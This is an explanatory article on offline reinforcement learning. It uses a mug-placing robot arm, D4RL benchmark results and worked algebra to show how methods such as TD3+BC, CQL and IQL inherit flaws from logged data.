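# How offline reinforcement learning inherits flaws from logged data

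## Learning from recorded decisions, and why methods stay close to them

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns a policy for making decisions from a fixed record of earlier decisions and their results. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by repeatedly acting, observing the outcome and adjusting. The offline version learns without acting, which suits work where a half-trained program could do harm. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of treating patients. No clinic would let a partly trained policy choose treatments, but the histories of past patients already show what physicians did and what followed. Older papers call this approach batch reinforcement learning.

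A record of past decisions does not show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Most methods deal with this by keeping the new policy close to the recorded decisions. This makes training more stable, but it also carries over the mistakes and biases in those decisions.

### A robot and its recordings

Suppose human operators spend some months steering a robot arm by remote control to put mugs on a shelf, while a computer logs their work. Each log entry records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The state is the situation as the sensors capture it, here a camera image and the positions of the joints. The action is the motor command the operator gave. The reward is a number that scores the immediate result, say 5 when a mug stands safely on the shelf and 0 otherwise. An episode covers the handling of one mug, and the return is the total reward over the episode,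 usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The operators' combined behaviour, however mixed their habits, is also a policy, called the behaviour policy. Training on the log produces the learned policy.

The learned policy should earn a higher return than the operators did, or there would be little point in using rewards. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives three reasons this is possible. A log usually mixes good and bad episodes, and a method can favour the good ones. It can also join parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. If one operator grips well but places badly, and another does the reverse, the log contains all the pieces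 of a good episode even though nobody performed one. Good behaviour in one situation may also carry over to similar ones.

Many methods train two functions, a critic and an actor. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The actor chooses the actions, and training shifts it towards those with high critic values. The advantage of an action is its value minus the policy's average value in the same state.

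### How an unrecorded action spoils the estimates

The critic learns from single log entries. For an entry with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves the estimate towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The Bellman update sets an action's value to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Actor-critic methods use the actor's choice instead of the highest-valued action, but the effect is much the same because training pushes the actor towards whatever the critic rates highest.

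The maximum runs over every action the arm could take in s′, including those no operator tried. Suppose the arm is holding a mug above the shelf. The operators always lowered it gently, and the critic has correctly learned a value of 5 for that. They never dropped it, which would have broken it and earned 0. But the critic is a neural network, which returns a number for any input, and it might return 8 for dropping the mug.

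In the entry just before, the arm carried the mug to the shelf for a reward of 0. With γ at 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, but it should be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Training fits the critic to 7.2, so a well recorded action now has a wrong value. The entry before that gets a target of about 6.5 instead of about 4.1, and the error spreads back this way to the start of the episode. Meanwhile, the actor shifts towards letting go. Each round of fitting also changes the network's other outputs. If fitting to the inflated values raises the estimate for letting go further, the next round starts with a larger error.

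This can happen even when the original errors average zero, because taking a maximum selects overestimates. Suppose letting go is truly worth 0, and its estimate is equally likely to be 8 too high or 8 too low. The maximum is 8 in the first case and 5 in the second, which averages 6.5, although the true best value is 5.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the underlying problem "extrapolation error", meaning the critic's error on actions that the data rarely or never contain. They trace it to several causes. The log may contain no similar data, or too few examples of what follows an action whose outcome is partly random. The action may also be so rare in the data that it has little effect on the fit, which weights each entry equally. In ordinary reinforcement learning the error tends to be corrected, because the robot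 tries letting go, breaks a mug and logs a 0. In offline learning the robot can't try the action, so the log never gains that entry.

The experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm of the time. In one experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing log, but only one chose the actions recorded in it. The agent that only learned from the log did worse in every trial. An agent trained on a large and varied log also did worse than the behaviour policy that produced it. Perhaps more surprisingly, so did an agent trained on a million steps from an expert. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took, and its value estimates grew without limit. Expert logs contain few mistakes, so they provide little evidence that mistakes lead to low reward.

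More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. If operators always lower mugs gently, another thousand hours of recordings would still contain no dropped mug. Levine and colleagues reproduce a test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which the return rose and then collapsed during training, and enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the collapse. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari video games, where the player picks from a short list of moves. It found that they mostly performed worse than the policy that had produced their data, and that the strongest performers had stable value estimates.

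### Four methods and where each stays close

The usual remedy is behaviour regularisation, a training term or constraint that keeps the learned policy near the behaviour policy. If training uses the critic's estimates only for actions similar to the recorded ones, the critic's errors can build up much less. Methods differ in where they apply the regularisation, and four methods recur throughout the literature.

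Behaviour cloning (BC) is supervised learning whose only objective is to match the recorded action in each state, ignoring reward. It has no critic, so it has no extrapolation error. *Expert or not?* (2025) points out that BC can do poorly when the data mix expert behaviour with behaviour irrelevant to the task. Even with flawless recordings, one mistake can take the robot into a situation that the operators never encountered, where further mistakes are likely. Levine and colleagues give a bound on expected mistakes that grows with the square of the episode's length.

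*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) introduces TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to the actor's training in TD3, an existing actor-critic algorithm. The actor maximises λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², where Q is the critic's value estimate, π(s) is the actor's choice, a is the recorded action and λ sets the balance between seeking high estimated value and staying close to the recorded action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the method as useful for teaching because this one line contains the trade-off at the centre of the field.

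Conservative Q-learning (CQL) applies the restraint to the critic (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). It adds a training term that lowers the value estimates of actions the current policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. If this penalty is strong enough, the critic's estimate of the policy's overall value stays below the true value. In the mug example, the 8 for letting go would fall below the 5 for lowering gently, so the actor would not shift toward letting go.

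Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates the critic on an unrecorded action. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) replace the maximum in the Bellman update with a separate estimate of the value of the better recorded actions in a state. A setting τ controls how selective this estimate is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that 0.5 gives the average value of the recorded actions, while settings near 1 approach the value of the best one. IQL then keeps its policy close to the data by cloning recorded actions, with more weight on those of high advantage.

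### The D4RL benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection of tasks and datasets built for the purpose. Each task pairs a fixed training dataset with a simulator in which anyone can run the finished policy and measure its return. The collection includes mazes, driving, and a simulated hand with 25 human demonstrations per task. The best-known tasks use three simulated walking or running robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

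For each robot, the datasets differ in which policy made the decisions. The random set comes from an untrained policy. For the medium set, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. Medium-replay contains everything such a policy did in training until it reached the medium level, including its poor early attempts. Medium-expert is half medium and half expert recordings. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also lists a set that contains only expert recordings.

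Raw returns differ widely between robots, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reference returns of about −280 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a policy with an average return of 5,000 scores about 42.5. A policy that outperforms the expert scores above 100.

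Fujimoto and Gu measured these average scores on HalfCheetah:

| Training data | BC | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 21.7 | 10.2 |
| Medium | 36.6 | 37.2 | 42.8 |
| Medium-replay | 34.7 | 41.9 | 43.3 |
| Medium-expert | 67.6 | 27.1 | 97.9 |
| Expert | 105.2 | 82.4 | 105.7 |

Because cloning copies the logged decisions, its results closely follow their quality. With medium data, TD3+BC scores about six points higher than cloning, but still less than halfway to expert level. Fu and colleagues found in 2020 that most algorithms did little better on medium-expert data than on medium data alone. A year later, TD3+BC came close to expert level on the mixed data, so a method that stays near its data can still favour the better part of it. CQL did worse on the mixed data than on medium data, but Fujimoto and Gu got lower scores from the original CQL code than its authors had reported,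 so the CQL scores here may understate the method's performance.

Average scores can also be misleading, since a mug-placing arm with a respectable average might still perform very badly in some episodes. Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten test episodes with the mean and found large gaps for every offline method they tried, while the same robots performed steadily when trained online.

### Three kinds of bad data

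The phrase "bad data" covers three separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest flaw in logged data is unskilled decisions. For example, a novice operator sets mugs down too near the edge, and many fall. The log accurately records these falls with a reward of 0, so a critic can learn that the edge is a poor place to put a mug. D4RL's random and medium datasets have this flaw.

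Systematically biased records are accurate entry by entry and misleading as a whole. Someone may have deleted the failed episodes before saving the log. Or the operators may have felt through the controls that certain mugs were greasy, which no sensor recorded, and slowed down for them. Greasy mugs slip more often, so the log associates slow placing with breakage, and a critic trained on it will undervalue care. The grease is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and its outcome. (Fu and colleagues also write of "biased" data, but they mean data that cover a narrow range of actions, which is a different complaint.)

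Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, describes a related case in which a cleaning robot's dataset includes moments when the robot was sitting on a shelf, which it could never reach in real use. Nothing in the data marks these entries as irrelevant, and they distort the value estimates.

A corrupted record is false, for example because a joint sensor drifted, a software fault counted a broken mug as a success, or an attacker edited the file. D4RL's standard robot datasets come from simulators that log states and rewards correctly, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method can handle corrupted records or hidden causes.

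In all three methods, staying close to the behaviour policy keeps the critic's errors under control but also preserves that policy's faults. Levine and colleagues, who argue for such constraints, acknowledge that the behaviour policy, and any policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy the data could support. The squared distance in TD3+BC measures how far the arm departs from the logged command, not whether that command was any good, so placing a mug in the middle of the shelf instead of at the edge can incur the same penalty as a reckless change of the same size.

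The drawback of staying close to the logged behaviour is clearest with random data. If the operators had pressed buttons at random, every action would appear in the log, so the critic would rarely have to extrapolate and staying close would bring little benefit. A penalty on distance from the behaviour policy would still hold the arm to near-random movements. The experiments roughly fit this account. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the cloning term from TD3+BC, performance fell sharply except on some of the random datasets. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on mixtures of random and expert recordings fell as the random share rose, though having fewer expert recordings may explain part of that.

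When the operators are unskilled but their records are neither biased nor corrupted, imitation draws the arm towards the edge of the shelf, while the rewards draw it away. Biased or corrupted records can push the critic's estimates in the wrong direction too, and then imitating the operators less closely doesn't help.

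## How the imitation term passes on poor decisions

Suppose the log is accurate and the critic has learned the true value of every action, so there is no extrapolation error. An actor trained on the unskilled operators' log still settles where the pull towards higher value and the pull towards copying the operators cancel out. For common penalties, simple algebra gives that point exactly.

### Squared distance from the recorded action

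The squared-distance penalty in TD3+BC is the simplest case. Let an action be a pair of numbers, the distances to the right and forward of the best spot on the shelf at which the mug lands. The best action is (0, 0), and value falls with the squared length of the action vector, so Q(a) = −‖a‖². The operators' placements scatter around (2, 2). With a fixed weight w on value, the actor maximises the following for each coordinate x:

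$$-w x^2 - (x-2)^2$$

The slope of this expression is −2wx − 2(x − 2), which is zero at

$$x = \frac{2}{1+w}$$

With w = 1, the mug lands at (1, 1), halfway between the operators' average and the best spot. Each coordinate falls to 0.5 with w = 3 and 0.2 with w = 9, but no finite weight brings it to 0. The value lost is 8/(1 + w)², which is 8 for a policy that copies the average placement, 2 at w = 1 and 0.08 at w = 9. The actor can therefore do far better than the operators but still keep a fixed fraction of their error, 1/(1 + w) for a given w.

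How much of the error survives also depends on how steeply Q falls away from the best action. If Q(a) = −k‖a‖², each coordinate settles at 2/(1 + wk) and the loss in value is 8k/(1 + wk)². When k is small, the actor copies the error almost in full but loses little value. When k is large, the value term outweighs the imitation term and removes most of the error. The loss peaks at k = 1/w. With w = 1, it is 2 at k = 1 and about 0.66 at both k = 0.1 and k = 10.

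TD3+BC adjusts the weight to the size of the critic's estimates. Fujimoto and Gu divide a constant, 2.5 by default, by the average absolute value of those estimates, so that the balance does not depend on the units of the reward. If the placements around (2, 2) have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, that average is 10 (8 from the squared distance of the centre and 2 from the scatter). The weight is then 0.25, and the mug lands at (1.6, 1.6).

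This rescaling compensates for multiplying the rewards by a constant but not for adding a constant to them. If every placement earned an extra 100 points, the average estimate would be about 90 and the weight about 0.03. Each coordinate would then settle near 1.95, even though the differences between placements would be the same.

### A KL penalty multiplies the logged frequencies

For policies that give a probability for each action, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With penalty strength α, learned policy π and behaviour policy π_b, the actor maximises in each state

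$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. That requires Q(a) − α ln[π(a)/π_b(a)] to be the same for every action the policy uses, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, describe the two extremes, though their α is the inverse of the one here. A very strong penalty returns the behaviour policy, and a very weak one gives a greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value. In between, the result is what Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a positive correlation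 between the optimal policy and the behaviour policy.

The effect is easiest to see with two actions. The odds of the good one are its probability divided by the probability of the bad one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{good})}{\pi(\text{bad})} = \ln\frac{\pi_b(\text{good})}{\pi_b(\text{bad})} + \frac{Q(\text{good})-Q(\text{bad})}{\alpha}$$

The learned policy's log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the operators' log-odds plus the value gap divided by α. Suppose placing a mug in the middle of the shelf is worth 1, placing it at the edge is worth 0, and α is 0.5. The gap then adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of choosing the middle by about 7.4. If the operators chose the middle 50% of the time, the learned policy chooses it about 88% of the time. That falls to about 45% if they chose it 10% of the time, about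 7% if they chose it 1% of the time, and 0 if they never chose it, regardless of how valuable the middle is.

The critic's estimates are identical in all these cases, so the difference comes only from the operators' habits. If the robot always takes the most probable action instead of sampling, it places every mug correctly when the operators did so more than about 12% of the time. Below that threshold, it places every mug at the edge.

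Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove two general properties of this solution. If the critic's estimates are exact, the learned policy is at least as good in every state as the reference policy, which is the policy from which the penalty measures distance. The learned policy also gives zero probability to any action to which the reference gives zero, so it cannot adopt a better action that the reference never takes.

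Hu and colleagues also point out that the squared distance in TD3+BC amounts to a KL penalty. If two policies are normal distributions with the same fixed variance, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The placement example confirms this. With a variance of 1 around (2, 2) and Q(a) = −‖a‖², the KL solution is a normal distribution whose centre in each coordinate is 2/(1 + 2/α). This matches the squared-error result with w = 2/α and equals 0.4 at α = 0.5.

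### Weighted cloning and value penalties

IQL clones each recorded action with weight exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β is a setting. It has no explicit penalty on distance, but with plenty of data and a flexible enough policy, the learned policy is proportional to π_b(a)exp(βA(a)). The advantage differs from Q only by an amount that is the same for every action in the state, which cancels out. Weighted cloning therefore has the same solution as a KL penalty with α = 1/β, and β = 2 reproduces the 45% and 88% above.

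Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that this step applies an implicit constraint. They note that small values of β make the result close to plain cloning, while larger ones approach the action with the highest estimated value. An important difference from TD3+BC is that IQL's policy never enters the critic's training targets, so whatever the policy copies from the operators does not affect the value estimates.

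CQL contains no imitation term at all and acts only on the critic's estimates. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a version with exact estimates for each state and action, this is equivalent to maximising the return implied by the logged transitions minus a penalty:

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\right)\right]$$

The average runs over the states that the learned policy would visit. For a single decision between two actions, let b be the share of the time the operators chose the good one and p the share for the learned policy. The penalty then simplifies to α(p − b)²/[b(1 − b)], and with a value gap of 1 the best choice is

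$$p = b + \frac{b(1-b)}{2\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 1. At α = 0.5, a good action that the operators took 10% of the time rises to 19%, and one they took half the time rises to 75%. (The strengths of the two penalties are on different scales, so these figures don't show that CQL copies more than a KL penalty does.)

The KL and CQL penalties do differ in shape. Before multiplying by α, the penalty for always taking an action that the operators took 1% of the time is ln(100), or about 4.6, under KL and 99 under CQL. CQL therefore penalizes rare actions much more heavily, including good ones. But it also allows the policy to take one action all the time while α is still above zero. The action logged 10% of the time reaches 100% once α falls to 0.05, whereas under KL it only approaches 100%.

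Kumar and colleagues describe CQL's effect on the critic as "gap-expanding". With a strong enough penalty, the critic overestimates the advantage of recorded behaviour over the actions the policy favours. This helps when the policy favours letting go of the mug in mid-air, but if the policy favours the middle of the shelf over the recorded placement at the edge, the critic undervalues the better action relative to the worse one.

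### The ceiling theorem and its test

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, with a squared-error penalty, training converges to a policy strictly worse than the optimal one whenever the recorded action in a state is not the best one and the weight on value is finite. The paper calls this a performance ceiling and offers a method that replaces some recorded actions with better ones before the actor copies them.

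The proof starts by assuming that training has settled on the optimal policy. Value is at its peak there, so the value term has zero slope. The imitation term has zero slope only where the actor's action equals the recorded one, and by assumption the recorded action differs from the optimal one. The total slope is therefore not zero, and the next training step would move the actor away from the optimal policy.

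The researchers tested this on a bandit, a task with a single decision and no next state, so no error could build up through the critic's targets. They used the value function from the placement example and drew 10,000 recorded actions from a normal distribution centred on (2, 2), with variance 1 in each coordinate. They then trained TD3+BC for 10,000 steps with each of three imitation terms: squared error, KL and weighted likelihood (the IQL type). All three policies stopped between the centre of the data and the best action. Weighted likelihood came closest to the best action, which the researchers suggest may be because it weights actions by advantage. The test shows that the algebra holds in real training code, but this result was almost certain, since any working optimiser will find the compromise its objective defines.

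The proof also relies on the best action lying strictly inside the permitted range. Suppose a robot should drive at its top speed of 1, value rises by one unit per unit of speed, and the operators drove at 0.5. The actor then chooses the speed x that maximises wx − (x − 0.5)², where w is the weight on value. This peaks at x = 0.5 + w/2, so any weight of 1 or more brings the robot to top speed despite the imitation term. The ceiling therefore need not apply to tasks in which the best action is to push a control to its limit.

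Hu and colleagues tested the same effect on simulated robots. They used four D4RL datasets: the medium-replay and medium-expert sets for Hopper and for the two-legged Walker2d. They cloned three policies from each dataset, one from the 5% of episodes with the highest returns, one from the middle 5% and one from the lowest 5%. They then trained TD3 with each clone as the reference policy. The policy trained with the top clone outperformed the one trained with the bottom clone on all four datasets, and each learned policy did about as well as its reference or better.

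Only the reference changed between these runs, so the result is good evidence that imitating a worse policy produces a worse learned policy. Copied bad decisions may not account for the whole effect, because a policy cloned from the worst episodes is trained on few of the states that good episodes reach, and its actions there may be close to arbitrary.

### Noisy operators and consistently wrong ones

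The ceiling theorem assumes one recorded action per state, and that action is wrong. Real logs contain many different actions in similar states, and then it matters how the errors are distributed. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, show that the average squared distance to the recorded actions splits into two parts. For n recorded actions with mean ā:

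$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert \pi - a_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \pi-\bar a\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert a_i-\bar a\rVert^2$$

The second part is the scatter of the recorded actions, which the actor cannot influence. The squared-error term therefore pulls the actor only towards the mean recorded action.

If operators with unsteady hands aim for the right spot and miss equally often in every direction, almost every placement in the log is wrong, but their mean is (0, 0), the best action. The imitation term then pulls the actor towards that action, and the actor settles there whatever the weight. With squared error, the ceiling exists only when the mean action differs from the best one, so *Proximal Action Replacement* is too broad in describing it as applying whenever the data contain suboptimal actions.

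Operators who consistently aim two centimetres too far forward create an error that more recordings do not reduce. The mean of 100 unsteady placements with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre typically misses the true centre by about 0.1 centimetres in each coordinate, and with 10,000 placements the miss shrinks to about 0.01 centimetres. The consistent error stays at 2 centimetres, and the actor's placements are still off by 2/(1 + w) centimetres.

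Most logs mix the two kinds of error. If novices who are off by 2 made 30% of the entries and experts with no consistent error made the rest, the mean is off by 0.6 and the actor keeps 0.6/(1 + w). Each operator influences the result in proportion to the number of entries they logged in similar situations, regardless of skill. If the novices handled all the tall mugs, the actor inherits their full error for tall mugs and none of it for other mugs.

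With KL penalties and weighted cloning, the learned policy keeps some of the operators' noise. If the operators' actions are centred on the best spot with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, then at α = 0.5 the learned policy is also centred there, with a variance of 0.2. A robot that samples from this policy loses 0.2 per coordinate on average, while one that always uses the centre loses nothing. *Proximal Action Replacement* extends its theorem to both methods by counting any remaining probability on worse actions as a loss. That is correct for a robot that samples, but in this example it overstates the loss for one that always uses the centre.

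Averaging can also do harm when every recorded action is good. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that starts midway between two endpoints and earns the reward by reaching either. The log contains successful drives to the left and to the right. A policy whose distribution can have only one peak averages the two, so the car stays where it is. The squared-error term in TD3+BC has the same weakness because it pulls the policy towards the mean action. If half the operators carried mugs around the left of an obstacle and half around the right, imitation would pull the arm towards the obstacle.

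### Why long tasks suffer more

When a task involves a single decision, a moderate imitation penalty leaves a moderate error. When success depends on a series of decisions, errors at later steps reduce the value of getting earlier ones right, so the penalty has more influence on decisions further from the reward.

Suppose a task consists of ten moves and gives a reward of 1 only if all ten are correct. The operators chose correctly half the time at each move, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.5. At the last move, the correct choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the policy chooses correctly 88% of the time, as before. One move earlier, the correct choice is worth only 0.88, because the policy may still fail at the last move. This smaller gap between the two choices means the policy chooses correctly only 85% of the time. If we repeat the calculation back to the first move, the correct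 choice there is worth only about 0.04, and the policy makes it 52% of the time, barely more often than the operators did. The policy completes the whole task about 2% of the time. It would complete a task of three such moves 61% of the time, and one of five moves 34% of the time.

Always taking the most probable action would fix this policy, since its probability of choosing correctly stays above 50% at every move. This would not work if the policy were trained on data from slightly worse operators. If they chose correctly 30% of the time, the learned policy would choose correctly only 42% of the time by the fourth move from the end, and its most probable action there would be the wrong one.

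Hu and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated seven-by-seven grid. The agent had to cross from the bottom left to the top right, losing 1 point per move and gaining 100 at the goal. The behaviour policy mostly moved away from the goal, going down and left 40% of the time each, and up and right only 10% each. The 10,000 recorded moves still contained the optimal route, and two methods without a fixed penalty for departing from the behaviour policy found it.

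A method with such a penalty did worse when the penalty was strong, even though the test used the most probable action in each square. By the log-odds formula, a correct move becomes more probable than a wrong one only if its value is higher by at least ln(4), or about 1.4, times the penalty strength. The experiment discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the 100 points at the goal count for about 31 at the opposite corner, twelve moves away. The differences in value between moves also shrink with distance from the goal, so the earliest decisions stay closest to the behaviour policy.

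The rescaling in TD3+BC adds to the problem. In a long task, the critic's estimate sums many rewards that hardly depend on the current action. Like the extra 100 points in the placement example, these rewards raise the average estimate, which lowers the weight on the differences between actions.

TD3+BC's scores fall steeply with maze size on AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal in a maze. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, TD3+BC averages 78.6 on the smallest maze, 3.0 on a medium one and 0.0 on a large one. IQL scores 87.5, 71.2 and 39.6 on the same datasets, so the data must contain usable routes. But IQL also clones recorded actions, so imitation alone can't explain the difference. TD3+BC also uses its actor's choices in the critic's targets, and errors in those targets can build up over more steps in a larger maze.

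### What a weaker penalty costs

If imitation holds the policy back, weakening the imitation penalty lets through good actions, but also actions whose value the critic overestimates. The penalty can't separate the two because the solution depends only on how often each action was logged and on its estimated value, and we can't tell from either whether the estimate is right. With a perfect critic, imitating less would always work.

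Suppose a policy trained with a KL penalty must make two separate decisions. The first is where on the shelf to place a mug. The operators placed it in the middle 10% of the time, and the critic correctly values the middle at 1 more than the edge. The second, from the earlier example, is whether to let go of a mug above the shelf, which the critic values at 8, or lower it gently, which it values at 5. The operators never let go, but the reference policy is a model trained to copy their behaviour, and it gives letting go a probability of 0.1%.

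| Penalty strength α | Places the mug in the middle | Lets go of the mug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 99% |

When the imitation term is set to the strength that mostly corrects the operators' bad habit, the robot drops nearly every mug. An action's probability depends exponentially on the value gap, so a large enough overestimate of its value outweighs even a very low logged frequency.

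Too little imitation also lowered benchmark scores far more than too much did. Choi and colleagues varied the constant that sets TD3+BC's weight on value, training on nine D4RL walking and running tasks with four runs for each setting. With the constant at 0.2, close to pure imitation, the average score was 62.6. Settings up to 3 averaged 66.6, and the best single setting was 3, near the default of 2.5. The average fell to 41.9 between 3 and 20, and to 19.3 between 20 and 80. In that last range, two-thirds of the combinations of task and setting scored below 20.

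Two theoretical results give this limited support. *Proximal Action Replacement* proves that the critic's lowest attainable training error rises at least in proportion to the squared distance between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. However, the constant of proportionality can be close to zero, and a critic that fits its training targets well can still misestimate the true returns.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives a number of episodes sufficient for one KL-penalised algorithm to find a near-optimal policy. That number contains the factor exp[ηH(H + 1)], where H is the number of steps in an episode and η is the inverse of the penalty strength. With η at 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is about 60,000. Halving the penalty raises it to about 3.6 billion, and doubling the number of steps instead raises it above 10¹⁸. The number of episodes is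 an upper bound, and the algorithm may need far less data in practice. Like the examples above, the bound gets worse when the penalty is weaker or the episodes are longer.

The best penalty strength also depends on the data. Hu and colleagues found that datasets of higher quality and lower diversity, such as expert recordings, need a stronger penalty than medium-quality ones. Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between constants of 2 and 3 in TD3+BC, but performance began to fall on some tasks at 1, where the imitation term dominates, and on some at 4, where the value term dominates. They tested this by running each trained policy in D4RL's simulators, but they point out that offline learning is meant to avoid such trials. Someone with only a log of mug placements therefore has no direct way to find out which setting is right.

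## What the guarantees say about data quality

The examples so far gave the learner exact values. A real learner estimates them from a finite log, and theorists have derived bounds on how much return it can lose as a result. The bounds involve how well the behaviour policy performed and how much of the best policy's behaviour the log contains, two properties that are easy to confuse.

### Suboptimality and the concentrability coefficient

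A learned policy's suboptimality is how far its expected return falls below that of the best possible policy, averaged over the logs that the same data collection process could have produced. If a correctly placed mug is worth 1 and an ideal robot never fails, a suboptimality of 0.1 means that the robot fails with one mug in ten on average.

Let d*(s, a) be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Let μ(s, a) be the share of log entries with that state and action. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

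$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If the optimal policy spends 2% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.5% of the log, C is at least 4. C equals 1 only when the log and the optimal policy have the same distribution of state-action pairs, and it is infinite when the log lacks a pair that the optimal policy uses. Che calls a finite C single-policy coverage. The stricter all-policy coverage requires the log to contain every pair that any policy might use.

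C measures how well the log covers what the optimal policy does, not how skilled the operators were. If a fraction p of the log comes from running the optimal policy, C is at most 1/p, however bad the rest is. A log with 5% ideal episodes and 95% botched ones therefore has a C of at most 20. But C is infinite if the log lacks even one movement that the optimal policy needs, even when the operators earn 95% of the possible return.

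### Bounds for cloning and for pessimistic learning

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with a pessimistic method that is easier to analyse than CQL. The method keeps a table of values and deducts a penalty from each reward. For a state-action pair that appears n times in the log, the penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so it might be 0.5 for a pair with 4 entries and 0.05 for a pair with 400.

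With S states, N logged steps and a horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps that count, the bounds on suboptimality are as follows, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{pessimistic: } \sqrt{\frac{CSH}{N}} + \frac{CSH}{N}$$

Take 100 states, a horizon of 10 and C = 1.01, which means nearly expert data:

| Logged steps | Cloning | Pessimistic learning |
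|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.051 | 0.032 + 0.001 = 0.033 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 + 0.00001 = 0.05 | 0.0032 + 0.00001 = 0.003 |

Cloning's bound is lower until the log reaches about 400,000 steps. After that, more data keeps lowering the pessimistic method's bound, while cloning's stays at 0.05.

The SH/N term in the cloning bound comes from states missing from the log. The robot seldom reaches a state rare enough to be missing, so each state adds at most about 1/N to the chance of reaching a missing one at a given step. Summing over S states and H steps bounds the total chance by about SH/N. The robot can lose at most its whole return of 1, so its expected loss from missing states has the same bound.

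The proof of the pessimistic bound has three steps. First, the penalties keep the learned policy's estimated value at or below its true value. Second, the method picks the policy with the highest estimate, so this estimate is at least as high as the optimal policy's. Third, the optimal policy's estimate is below its true value by at most about twice the penalties along its path. Poor data on bad actions therefore does no harm, because it only lowers their estimates. The bound depends on how often the log contains the optimal policy's choices, which is why it includes C and not the behaviour policy's return.

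### How much the cloning bound reveals

Kumar and colleagues assume that no episode returns more than 1, as in a task that either succeeds or fails. No policy can then lose more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Cloning's permanent term reaches 1 at C = 1 + 2/H, which is 1.2 for a horizon of 10 and 1.02 for a horizon of 100. The pessimistic bound drops below 1 once N exceeds about 2.6CSH. With 100 states and a horizon of 10, that takes about 2,600 steps at C = 1.01 and 52,000 at C = 20.

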